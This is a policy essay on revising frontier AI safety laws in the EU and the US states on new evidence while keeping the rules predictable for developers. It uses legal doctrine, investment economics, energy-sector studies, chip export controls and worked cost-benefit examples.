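# Revising Frontier AI Regulation on New Evidence While Keeping Rules Predictable for Firms

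## Why frontier AI rules must change and why developers need to plan

Frontier AI regulation covers the most capable artificial intelligence models and the companies that train them, known as frontier developers. The first such laws date from 2024 to 2026. Legislators wrote them with little evidence about how dangerous the models are, how well safety tests work, or which precautions are worth their cost. Most of the laws provide for later revision. But developers spend money on compliance well before a duty takes effect, and a revision can make part of that spending useless. Environmental, nuclear and energy regulators have dealt with the same problem for decades.

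The European Union had to revise its AI Act before the law was finished. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended purpose, with strict obligations for software that screens job applicants but not for spam filters. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, whose underlying model has no single purpose and can suggest a diagnosis, write a poem or produce software. The draft would have treated diagnosis as high-risk but not poetry, and the risk level of the software would have depended on where somebody used it. Legislators responded by adding a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. It gives developers duties that apply however people use their models, and reserves the heaviest duties for developers of the most capable models.

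People disagree about how much of a surprise this was. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) points out that the Future of Life Institute and others warned of the gap in a public consultation in August 2021. The institute is a non-profit that lobbied on the Act and employs Uuk. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council, where member states negotiate, suggested treating general-purpose AI separately, and by late 2022 the member states had agreed on some obligations. In Uuk's account, ChatGPT only made the problem politically impossible to ignore. He has an interest in telling the story this way, but the dates support him. They also show how little the early warnings achieved by themselves. The tiered regime for foundation models first appeared in the European Parliament's position of June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT, and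 negotiators settled its final form that December.

The redesign was possible because the Act was still a draft. Had the EU adopted it in the summer of 2022, the Commission would have had to propose an amendment to a finished law, and companies would already have been organising their compliance around the old categories. Broader wording would not have helped much, because a court can interpret "AI system" broadly enough to cover a new technique, but it cannot interpret a classification by purpose as a classification by capability.

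### Where a rule is written

How long a rule takes to change depends partly on the kind of document that contains it. The highest is a statute, which only a legislature can amend. The AI Act took a little over three years from proposal to adoption in June 2024. American states have been quicker. California's SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025 and became law on 29 September, according to the bill history in Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), but the governor had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, the year before. Congress has been slower. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that no part of a federal package that began as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026 had reached the House floor by September, when Representative Jay Obernolte, one of its two sponsors, called the process "frustratingly slow".

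Agency regulations rank below the statute, and an executive body issues them under a power the statute grants. The EU's version is the delegated act, which the Commission uses to amend or supplement limited parts of a law. A change at this level usually takes between a few months and two years, depending on how much consultation the agency must hold, and it cannot go beyond the power granted.

Technical standards state legal duties in engineering terms. Committees of experts write them, often slowly. The European standards for high-risk AI systems came so late that the EU postponed the duties that rely on them. A code of practice is less formal. The AI Act instructed the AI Office, a new body inside the Commission, to organize the drafting of one for general-purpose models. Providers that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance. According to Uuk, nearly a thousand stakeholders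 took part in the drafting. The code was published on 10 July 2025, about thirteen months after the Act's adoption. More than twenty providers signed it, but Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Guidance is a regulator's explanation of how it reads the law. An agency can in principle revise it in weeks, but the process can take months. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that consultation on the Commission's draft guidelines for classifying high-risk systems closed in July 2026 and that there was still no final version on 20 November.

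A document's formal rank does not reliably predict how long it takes to adopt. California passed a statute in less time than the EU needed to produce a voluntary code. But details set at lower levels can be changed without reopening the whole law. This matters more to a developer than how many months the change takes, because a legislature that reopens a statute can change anything in it.

American state laws also bind large developers to rules they write themselves. Each must publish a frontier AI framework that sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A developer can change its framework at any time, but it must publish the new version promptly, with a justification in New York and Illinois. The old version binds the developer until the new one is published, and in those two states a developer that breaks its own framework commits an offence that carries a fine.

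### What a revision can alter

A revision can change who must comply, what they must do, when the duty starts, and how the authorities enforce it. New York changed all four within nine months in one law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature passed the act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that amendments would follow, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* sets out this sequence.

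New York's RAISE bill of June 2025 covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the law applies, and imposes the heavier duties only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up that had spent $150 million on computing and had $50 million in annual revenue, a large developer under the June bill, would not have to write a framework under the final text. It would still have to publish reports on its models and report serious incidents if it trained above the threshold.

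The final text also dropped the earlier bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The start date moved from ninety days after enactment to 1 January 2027. Maximum penalties fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amendment also created an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services to run the scheme.

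These changes affect a company in very different ways. A lower fine reduces the penalty for failing to comply but leaves the compliance work the same. A later date gives the company more time to prepare. Removing a release ban changes what it may sell, and a new definition of coverage determines whether it needs a compliance programme at all. A firm that complains about unstable rules could mean any of these changes, so it is useful to ask which.

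### The laws as they stand

As of December 2026, the main frontier AI laws in the EU and the United States are the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models and three state laws, in California, New York and Illinois. The Illinois law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, closely follows the other two (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026).

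| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, chapter on general-purpose models | All providers of such models in the EU; extra duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Technical documentation, information for downstream developers, copyright policy, summary of training content. With systemic risk: model evaluations, adversarial testing, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
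| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million annual revenue | Transparency report for each new model, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection. Large developers: published framework | In force since 1 January 2026; first official incident summaries due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers: framework, registration, regular summaries of risk from internal use | 1 January 2027 |
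| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection and a yearly independent audit of large developers | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

California, New York and Illinois agree on coverage, which saves developers a good deal of work, but they agree less on duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the Illinois audit as the most significant departure, since neither California nor New York requires one. Coverage may also change, because California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53 every year and can recommend new ones to the legislature.

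A federal statute could change all three American rows. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would set national duties for frontier developers and bar states from adding new substantive duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. According to Trahan's November summary, the bill would let more protective state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the text was still under revision at the end of November and that no federal statute yet overrode any state law. A developer planning for 2028 therefore has to allow for the Illinois audit, a federal audit in its place, or perhaps both.

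### Two speeds

The AI Act's history shows roughly how far law lags behind the technology. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months after the Commission proposed the Act, about halfway between the proposal and the law's adoption. The first binding duties on providers of such models took effect 32 months after that release, and the Commission could not fine a provider until 44 months after it. The gap is longer for older models, whose providers have until August 2027 to comply.

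State laws have shortened the interval but not eliminated it. SB 53 applied to developers less than a year after it was introduced, but the RAISE Act will take effect about eighteen months after the legislature first passed it. Illinois will not require its first audits until a year after that.

At a debate in Washington in December 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year federal bar on state AI laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The remark is rhetoric rather than evidence, but the AI Act took roughly three years to go from proposal to adoption, and in that time its central method of classification stopped working for the most important new models.

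The mismatch helps explain why the state laws prescribe few specific precautions. Instead, they require a developer to write, publish and follow its own safety plan, which can change with the technology without a vote in the legislature. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. But transparency laws guarantee less about what developers will do than prescriptive rules would.

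### What developers decide in advance

A company can draft a required disclosure report quickly, but the work behind it takes much longer. A good part of that work has to begin before the company knows exactly what the finished model can do.

Planning has to start with training, because a large run occupies expensive hardware for months. Under the Illinois and New York texts, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model above the threshold, well before it has anything to sell. The operations counted toward the threshold also include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts). A developer that spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning ends at 1.1 × 10²⁶, above the threshold in all three states. If it had planned to stay below, it has to count both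 stages when it sets the budget for the second. The $500 million revenue test is based on the preceding calendar year, so a growing firm can become a large developer on January 1 without changing its models.

A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the day it releases a model, and must disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It therefore needs tests, testers and access arrangements in place while the model is still in development. Sometimes the deadline falls before release, because the developer must describe in its framework how it reviews risks before using a model extensively within the company.

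Security measures take longer to build and are harder to undo. The framework must cover how the company protects unreleased model weights, the parameters produced by training. Anyone who stole them could run the model. Protecting them can require redesigning networks, installing new hardware and further restricting which employees have access. Once a company describes such measures in its framework, the attorney general can hold it to them, which is a reason to settle the engineering plan before publishing the framework.

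Reporting deadlines affect how developers need to staff their teams. California allows fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, so a developer could comply in 2026 with a small legal team and a weekly meeting. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which requires people on duty at weekends with the authority to decide. California's SB 1047 had included a 72-hour deadline and a yearly independent audit, but the state dropped both from the successor bill, SB 53. Within ten months of SB 53's signature, New York had enacted the 72-hour deadline and Illinois had enacted both the deadline and the audit, so a company that had treated California's compromise as settled policy had to revise its plans.

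Notice periods have varied a lot. New York's final text gave developers nine months. But according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), the state opened the registration portal only on 10 November 2026, which left about seven weeks to file. Illinois gave just under six months for registration and incident reports and almost eighteen months for the audit.

The audit may need all of that time. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor with experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and assesses the company's internal controls and its compliance with the law. A developer must find a qualified firm, agree on security terms for the visits, and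 keep records through 2027 that the auditor can check in 2028. A company that first crosses the revenue threshold after the start date gets 90 days.

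## What predictability means and what its absence costs

A developer preparing for the first Illinois audits in 2028 can learn from the statute what the auditor will examine, but not whether a federal audit will replace the state one or whether the auditor will consider the developer's controls good enough. Longer notice would help the developer with a switch to a federal audit, but it would not help it predict an auditor's judgment. A firm may want to foresee at least five things about a rule, and it can know a lot about some of them and little about others.

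| Aspect | The firm's question | Example from current AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Content | What exactly must we do? | A 72-hour reporting deadline is clear; the EU duty to mitigate "systemic risks" is much less so |
| Timing | When does the duty start or change? | New York set 1 January 2027; the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems |
| Direction | Will the rule get stricter or looser? | California dropped a yearly audit from its bill, and Illinois then adopted one |
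| Procedure | Who can change the rule, and by what steps? | California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53 every year, but only the legislature can amend them |
| Application to its own case | Does the rule cover us, and how will an authority judge what we did? | A firm with revenue near $500 million may not know until December whether it will count as a large developer |

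Direction affects what a firm can safely do early, though it gets less attention than the others. If a rule can only become stricter, a firm can build to a higher standard than the law requires and expect to use what it has built. A developer that set up a weekend incident team in 2025 did more than California required, but it was ready for New York's 72-hour deadline. If the rule may also become looser, building early can be a mistake, as it was for companies that hurried to meet the EU's original deadlines for high-risk systems.

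### Precise rules and broad principles

A rule can stay the same for years and still leave people unsure what to do. After Congress repealed the national speed limit in 1995, Montana required daytime drivers only to keep their speed "reasonable and proper" for the conditions. In 1996 a trooper ticketed a driver, Rudy Stanko, for doing 85 miles per hour, but at trial gave no opinion on what speed would have been lawful. The state's supreme court struck the rule down as too vague in 1998, and the legislature set a limit of 75 the following year. Drivers could have planned more easily around a numerical limit, even if the legislature had changed it every other year.

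*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to work out how specific frontier AI rules should be, also uses speed limits as its example. Policymakers decide what a specific rule requires when they draft it, whereas a company decides what a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" requires when it interprets and acts on it, and the regulator judges the result afterwards, case by case. Specific rules give more legal certainty and make compliance easier to check, but they go out of date sooner, and companies may treat them as boxes to tick. Principles need fewer updates, but firms may do too much or too little, depending on their risk tolerance, and regulators have more room to be arbitrary.

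The number of amendments is a poor measure of predictability. Suppose one state requires "reasonable" security for model weights and never amends the law. Another lists the required controls, revises the list every second January, and gives a year's notice of each revision. In the first state, a developer that spends $40 million on security cannot be sure it has done enough until an attorney general or a court decides, perhaps after a theft. In the second, the developer always knows the list for the next one to three years, though not beyond that, so it can buy equipment knowing how long it is sure to comply.

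Schuett and colleagues nonetheless recommended starting with principles, under close supervision, and moving towards specific rules as safety practices mature. They thought regulators knew too little in 2024 to write good detailed rules, and that detailed rules written too early might fail to reduce the risk. Their recommendation also depends on an explicit assumption that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, because there are only a handful of them and they are worth billions. They added that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if legal certainty were a main objective.

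The assumption is reasonable for judging whether these companies would survive a change of rules, but weaker for judging whether they would spend money on complying before they know what the rules will be. Even a company that can afford to waste $25 million has a reason to avoid doing so.

The American state laws fall in between. A large developer knows its duties well because it wrote its own framework, but it cannot know whether legislators will keep accepting this arrangement.

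### What the law protects

Legal philosophers have long held that rules need some constancy to count as law. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Lon Fuller describes a king, Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways, one of which is amending his code so often that his subjects cannot guide their conduct by it. Fuller thought that frequent change and retroactive legislation do closely related harm, because both defeat plans that people made under the earlier rule. But he doubted that a constitution could set a useful limit on how much the law may change.

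EU courts treat legal certainty as a general principle of EU law, which requires that people be able to know precisely what obligations a rule places on them. In 2005 security staff at Vienna airport made Gottfried Heinrich leave a plane because he had tennis rackets in his hand luggage. The EU list of prohibited articles was in an annex that the Commission had never published. In 2009 the Court of Justice relied on legal certainty to hold that the annex could not impose obligations on individuals.

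A separate EU doctrine, the protection of legitimate expectations, deals with people who relied on the old rule, but it gives companies only limited protection. The Court has repeatedly held that traders cannot expect an existing situation to last when the EU institutions have discretion to change it. A firm has a stronger claim if an authority gave it precise assurances or induced the conduct that the new rule penalises. In *Mulder* (1988), the Court sided with a Dutch farmer who had stopped delivering milk for five years in return for an EU payment. New rules had then denied him a milk quota because he had produced nothing in the reference year.

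American courts make a similar distinction. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to apply a 1991 statute allowing damages for workplace harassment to harassment that predated it. The Court presumes that a statute does not attach new legal consequences to completed events unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. But it also said that a law is not retroactive merely because it upsets expectations, and gave the example of a gambling ban that harms someone who has already begun to build a casino. A developer with a half-built compliance system is in much the same position when the rule changes.

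The main authority on how agencies may change policy is *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), which arose after the Federal Communications Commission stopped tolerating isolated expletives on television in 2004. The Supreme Court held that an agency must acknowledge a change in policy and give good reasons for it, but need not prove the new policy better than the old one. The agency must give a more detailed justification if the old policy created serious reliance interests. When the case returned in 2012, the Court set aside the findings against Fox and a fine of about $1.24 million against ABC because the broadcasts had aired before the agency announced its new policy.

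A frontier developer can expect some protection against punishment for conduct that was lawful at the time, and against an agency that changes course without explanation. It can expect very little protection against a properly enacted rule that makes its equipment useless from next year, which is usually the more important risk for a company deciding what to build.

### How much a known procedure helps

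If rules have to change, legislators can still make the process of changing them predictable. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, draws on a survey of eight EU digital laws to argue that legislators should stop trying to write rules for technologies nobody has seen yet. In 2026 he extended the argument to legal certainty, which in his view does not require fixed rules. Companies can anticipate changes if the law specifies in advance which indicators trigger a review, when regular reviews take place and what steps follow. Each review would end in either a specific proposal or a reasoned decision to leave the rules unchanged. He accepts that constantly changing requirements would undermine business planning.

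This is a persuasive account of the legal principle. A company under such a regime knows its obligations today, and EU law does not entitle it to know those of 2030. But a company may need to know something about its 2030 obligations before it builds. It can learn the date of a review, who will conduct it and which statistics they will consult, and still have no idea whether the duty will double or disappear. Of the five aspects, a public procedure improves timing and procedure but does little for content and direction.

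American wind power is a useful test because its main federal subsidy, a tax credit, had a published expiry date for many years, and Congress repeatedly renewed it, sometimes late. The economist Luming Chen describes this cycle of enactment, expiry and renewal as itself a source of uncertainty that leads investors to focus on near-term incentives when they should be planning further ahead. The known expiry date helped produce a rush at the end of 2012, as developers hurried to finish projects before the credit lapsed. New capacity fell from about 13 gigawatts that year to about 1 gigawatt in 2013, even though Congress extended the credit in the first days of January.

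A revision procedure is more useful to a company when it also limits the possible outcomes. Schrepel's design does this in part, since legislators would keep fundamental principles in the main statute, which changes slowly, and let technical details change faster. But Schrepel counts compute limits and model-size triggers among the technical details. The fast procedure would therefore decide whether the law covers a developer near the compute threshold, and coverage is one of the things firms most need to foresee. A cap on how far the threshold could move in one revision would help such a developer more than a published timetable would.

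### When it pays to wait

Economists use the option value of waiting to explain how unpredictable rules affect spending. A firm that makes an investment it cannot undo gives up the chance to decide later with better information, and that chance has value if better information is coming.

Suppose a developer is considering a compliance system that costs $40 million. The legislature may change the rule within a year, which would make $25 million of the system worthless. Waiting for the legislature to decide would avoid that loss but cost $5 million in, say, delayed contracts and temporary measures. If the chance of a change is 30 percent, the expected loss from building now is 0.3 × $25 million = $7.5 million. This is more than the cost of waiting, so the developer waits.

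A firm that cares only about average outcomes waits when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability of change, *L* is the loss it would cause and *C* is the cost of waiting. Here the two sides are equal when *p* is 5/25, or 20 percent, and the developer builds now if the probability is lower. Only the part of the $40 million that a rule change would destroy counts as a loss, because the developer will need some system either way.

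Lawmakers can therefore get the system built without promising to keep the rule unchanged. If they keep the risk of change at 30 percent but reduce the loss to $10 million, the expected loss is $3 million and the developer builds. With the smaller loss, it would build at any probability of change below 50 percent. Lawmakers can reduce the loss by grandfathering, which lets existing systems continue under the old rule. The developer can also reduce it on its own by choosing equipment that would be useful under either rule. Lowering the probability of change also works if the developer believes the lower figure. It may not believe it if lawmakers would later gain from breaking their word.

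A known review date helps the developer in the same example even when the outcome is uncertain. If the decision is six months away, waiting costs half as much, so the developer waits whenever the chance of change is above 10 percent. Just after a review, with four years until the next one, waiting would cost $20 million, so the developer would build unless the chance of change was above 80 percent. It would also get four years of use from the system. A fixed calendar is better for firms than endless uncertainty because it gives them a good period for building after each review, but they still have a strong reason to hold back before the next one.

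Waiting costs the company $5 million, but for safety rules the developer's calculation leaves out the risk to other people. If the system would have protected model weights from theft, they bear that risk for the year it does not exist.

### Evidence from power plants and stock prices

Power plants are good for testing this theory because they are expensive, last for decades and cannot move. Ishii and Yan (2004), in *Investment under Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied investment in American power generation from 1996 to 2000, when many states were considering whether to restructure their electricity markets. The state-level data were consistent with a substantial option value of waiting.

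Many states had adopted renewable portfolio standards, which oblige utilities to get a set share of their electricity from renewable sources. Some of those states had earlier restructured their electricity markets and then repealed the reform. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, took the repeal as a sign that the state might reverse its renewable standard too, and found that firms invested less in new renewable plants in those states.

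*Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, a 2011 presentation of Fabrizio's work, reports that 24 states passed restructuring laws between 1996 and 2001, and that eight of them repealed those laws between 2001 and 2007. Fabrizio used plant data for 1990 to 2010 to compare annual investment before and after each renewable standard (RPS). Average new renewable capacity rose from 28 to 204 megawatts a year in states without a repeal, and from 45 to 108 in states with one. In regressions that also accounted for factors such as electricity prices, population and the political make-up of the legislature, the negative effect of an earlier repeal was large enough to cancel the estimated benefit of the standard. "There is no significant [RPS] impact in those states," she told The Daily Free Press, a student newspaper.

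Fabrizio also separated the unmet demand created by a state's own standard from that created by standards in the surrounding region. An earlier repeal greatly weakened investors' response to the state's own demand but had no measurable effect on their response to regional demand. This is what one would expect if investors were worried about the state's policy in particular, because a plant that can sell across the state border depends less on that policy.

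The sample is small and the measure of uncertainty is indirect. Only eight states repealed, and the presentation's averages for the period after their standards rest on 26 yearly observations. States that abandon one reform may also differ from others in ways that discourage wind farms. Fabrizio reported finding neither such differences nor earlier diverging trends, and she got consistent results when she predicted repeal from institutions such as elected utility commissioners. She left open whether the findings extend beyond electricity. A later review of the power sector, *Greening the power generation sector*, found the deterrent effect of uncertainty on investment "largely confirmed", with some mitigating factors.

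*Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom and Davis, 2016) is the best-known economy-wide study. It builds an index by counting articles in ten leading American newspapers that mention the economy, uncertainty and a policy term such as "regulation" or "Congress". Students also read 12,000 articles to check the computer's counts. The two versions of the index moved closely together, with a quarterly correlation of 0.86.

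Baker and colleagues found that an increase in their index of economic policy uncertainty as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 tends to be followed by a fall of about 6 percent in gross investment and 0.35 percent in employment. This is weak evidence about cause, as they acknowledge, because a recession makes firms invest less and also makes politicians argue about policy. The index also rises with wars and close elections, so the 6 percent doesn't measure the effect of revising a regulation.

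Their data on individual companies are more relevant here. When newspapers wrote more about uncertain financial regulation, options prices implied larger swings in financial firms' share prices. The federal government buys very little from those firms, so its purchases cannot explain the link. Their data also show that firms selling more to the government cut investment more when policy uncertainty rises, and that general market anxiety does not explain this.

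Theoretical predictions are also mixed. Baker and colleagues mention older models in which uncertainty can raise investment if a firm can expand cheaply when conditions turn out well and shrink cheaply when they do not. The case for waiting to invest depends on the spending being hard to reverse.

### Export controls on AI chips

AI companies have already been through several abrupt rule changes, on exports rather than safety. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last week in office. The rule sorted countries into three groups, limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy, and restricted exports of the weights of the most capable closed models. Companies had to comply from 15 May, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Companies that had prepared on time had largely wasted their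 effort and spent money they could have saved by waiting.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, faced higher costs. It had designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market to stay within the performance limits that the United States set in October 2023. On 9 April 2025, the US government told the company it would need a licence to export the chip to China. Nvidia booked a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments (NVIDIA, 2025). It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the change, and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

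The government then reversed the policy. In August 2025 it granted licences for some Chinese customers, but the resulting sales brought in only about $60 million, partly because Chinese authorities were by then discouraging purchases. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of a more powerful chip, the H200. The government licensed small quantities in February 2026, but Nvidia had earned nothing from those licences by the end of that month.

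Nvidia's H20 chip shows that precise rules can make a reversal more expensive. The 2023 limits were numerical, so Nvidia could design a product to fit just inside them. Although the company could predict the rule's content very well, it could not foresee when or in which direction the rule would next change, and under the licensing system each sale depended on a separate decision. A vaguer limit would probably have discouraged Nvidia from building so much stock for one rule and one market.

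Yet AI investment grew greatly during this period. Fortune (2026) described hundreds of billions of dollars in capital spending on AI. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge was about a tenth of its revenue for the quarter and 2 percent for the year. The Energy Mag reports that after the H20 restriction, the revenue "stretch" goal in Nvidia's executive pay scheme fell from $190 billion to $160 billion. Actual revenue was $215.9 billion, NVIDIA reported, up 65 percent on the year before. In the quarter to July 2026, data-centre revenue was up 117 percent on a year earlier, according to NVIDIA (2026), and the company's forecast of $108 billion for the following quarter assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China.

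These figures rule out the claim that unpredictable export rules stopped the AI boom. They do not show that the reversals cost little, because nobody can observe what companies would have invested under steadier rules. The boom also makes waiting more expensive. If a delay would cost the developer in the earlier example $50 million instead of $5 million, the developer should build now even if it is certain to lose the $25 million. When demand is growing this fast, unpredictable rules are more likely to cause write-offs than delays.

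Unpredictable rules may delay compliance spending more than spending on chips. A data centre keeps most of its value whatever New York decides about incident reports, but a reporting system built for New York's rules could lose much of its value if they change, like the plants in Fabrizio's study that depended on one state's policy. Delaying compliance may also cost a developer less than delaying chip purchases, because New York's $1 million maximum fine for a first violation is far less than a competitor could gain from a few months' lead in computing capacity. Developers will not put off everything, since they have their own reasons to protect valuable model weights. The work most at risk of delay is what they would do only because a particular law requires it, such as preparing for an outside audit.

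## How much new evidence should be enough to change a rule

A regulator deciding whether to change a rule has much the same problem as a developer deciding whether to build. It can act now on weak evidence or wait for better evidence. If it tightens a rule against a danger that isn't real, companies pay for unnecessary precautions, and pay again when the regulator reverses itself. If it waits and the danger is real, other people suffer the harm.

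A regulator could tighten a rule when the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost. The expected benefit is the probability that the harm is real, *p*, times the harm the new rule would prevent, *H*. The expected cost is the cost of making the change, *K*, including firms' compliance spending, plus the cost of undoing it, *U*, times the probability that the change was a mistake, 1 − *p*. The regulator would therefore tighten when *p* × *H* > *K* + (1 − *p*) × *U*.

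### A worked example

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model can seriously damage company networks. If it can, a stricter security rule would prevent $300 million of harm. The rule would cost $50 million to introduce, and another $30 million to undo if the model turns out not to be capable of such damage. The expected benefit is $30 million and the expected cost is $50 million + 0.9 × $30 million = $77 million, so the regulator keeps the old rule.

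The regulator then has the model tested, and the test flags it. The test flags 80 percent of dangerous models, but also 20 percent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 80 of them along with 180 of the 900 safe ones. So 80 of the 260 flagged models, or about 31 percent, are dangerous. The expected benefit of the new rule is now about $92 million and the expected cost about $71 million, so the regulator should tighten.

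The model is still more likely to be safe than dangerous. With these figures, the break-even probability of danger is (*K* + *U*) / (*H* + *U*) = 80/330, or about 24 percent, so a regulator that acted only when danger was more likely than not would wait too long.

How far a flag moves the probability depends on both of the test's error rates.

| Dangerous models the test flags | Safe models it flags | Probability of danger after a flag | Tighten? |
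|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 64% | Yes |
| 50% | 5% | 53% | Yes |
| 80% | 20% | 31% | Yes |
| 95% | 30% | 26% | Barely |
| 80% | 30% | 23% | No |
| 50% | 20% | 22% | No |

When few models are dangerous, false alarms matter a great deal. A flag from a test that misses half the dangerous models but rarely flags a safe one is much stronger evidence than a flag from a test that catches nearly all the dangerous models but also flags 30 percent of the safe ones. Regulators have to guess at these rates because nobody can measure how many dangerous models a test catches until there are some confirmed dangerous models to try it on.

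The size of the harm can matter more than the test result. If the new rule would prevent $3 billion of harm, the break-even probability falls to 2.6 percent. The regulator should have tightened the rule before the test, and even a clean result would not reverse that decision, because it lowers the probability from 10 to 2.7 percent, still just above break-even. Two people who agree on every test result can therefore disagree about the rule if one of them assumes a much larger harm.

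The formula also compares acting now with never acting, which is often the wrong comparison. Tightening immediately after the flag has an expected net gain of about $22 million. Waiting for a second, equally good test with independent errors, and tightening only if it also flags the model, has an expected net gain of about $50 million if no harm occurs in the meantime. Waiting is no longer better if about 40 percent or more of the harm would occur before the second result. So even when the simple rule favours action, a regulator can reasonably wait if it expects good evidence soon and the harm would arrive slowly.

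### Loosening a rule

The same reasoning applies to repealing a rule. Suppose the stricter rule is in force and will cost firms another $40 million over the next few years. Repealing it costs $10 million. If the danger is real after all, repeal allows $300 million of harm, and restoring the rule costs $30 million. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, repeal is worthwhile when 40 is greater than 10 + *p* × 330, or when *p* is below about 9 percent. At 10 percent, the regulator keeps the rule, but a clean result from the original test would justify repealing it.

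With these figures, the regulator tightens the rule above 24 percent, loosens it below 9 percent, and keeps the current rule in between. The gap exists because changing a rule is expensive. It helps firms because small shifts in the evidence do not change their duties. If the regulator published both thresholds, firms could also judge how close a change was.

Evidence for loosening a rule is harder to interpret than evidence for tightening it. Five years without an accident may mean that the rule was never needed, or that it works. A regulator can learn more by exempting a few firms for a trial period, or by comparing its own accident record with that of a state without the rule.

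### The dispute over evidence-based policy

How much evidence to demand became a political question in California in 2024, during the fight over SB 1047. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom, in his veto, called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, proposed that risks meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policy.

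The case for a high standard assumes that committal rules are hard to reverse and that nobody can yet estimate the risks well. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, added that regulators should first understand the marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. In the formula, *U* is large, *p* is little better than a guess, and *H* should include only the additional harm. These are good reasons for caution about a rule that bans a product. Bommasani's group still wanted governments to act, and called for model evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring.

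One reply to demands for evidence, made in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, is that for the worst risks we should hope never to have the evidence, because it would be the catastrophe itself. That is true of evidence from the disaster, but regulators can also learn from tests, near misses and smaller accidents of the same kind. Demanding evidence therefore doesn't have to mean waiting for a disaster, unless the people demanding it refuse to say in advance which lesser events would count.

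In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raise a different objection, that a high bar can prevent people from ever getting the evidence. They point out that developers hold much of the information and choose what to publish, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. They add that the Bommasani article did not list company ties held by five of its seventeen authors. That is a reason to read the article more carefully, but it doesn't show that its argument is wrong.

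The proposal in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* depends on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a nutrition labeling requirement is process regulation. The paper accepts that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argues that it is also a reason to adopt process rules sooner. It lists fifteen process measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

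The worked example gives a rough value for a process rule, in this case a duty to run the test and report the result. The regulator would do nothing without the test, but with it, the regulator tightens the rule after a flag and otherwise leaves it alone. The average gain is $5.6 million, counting all the models that pass. This supports Casper and colleagues up to a point, because information can be valuable even when it usually changes nothing, but the duty is worth imposing only if it costs less than that gain.

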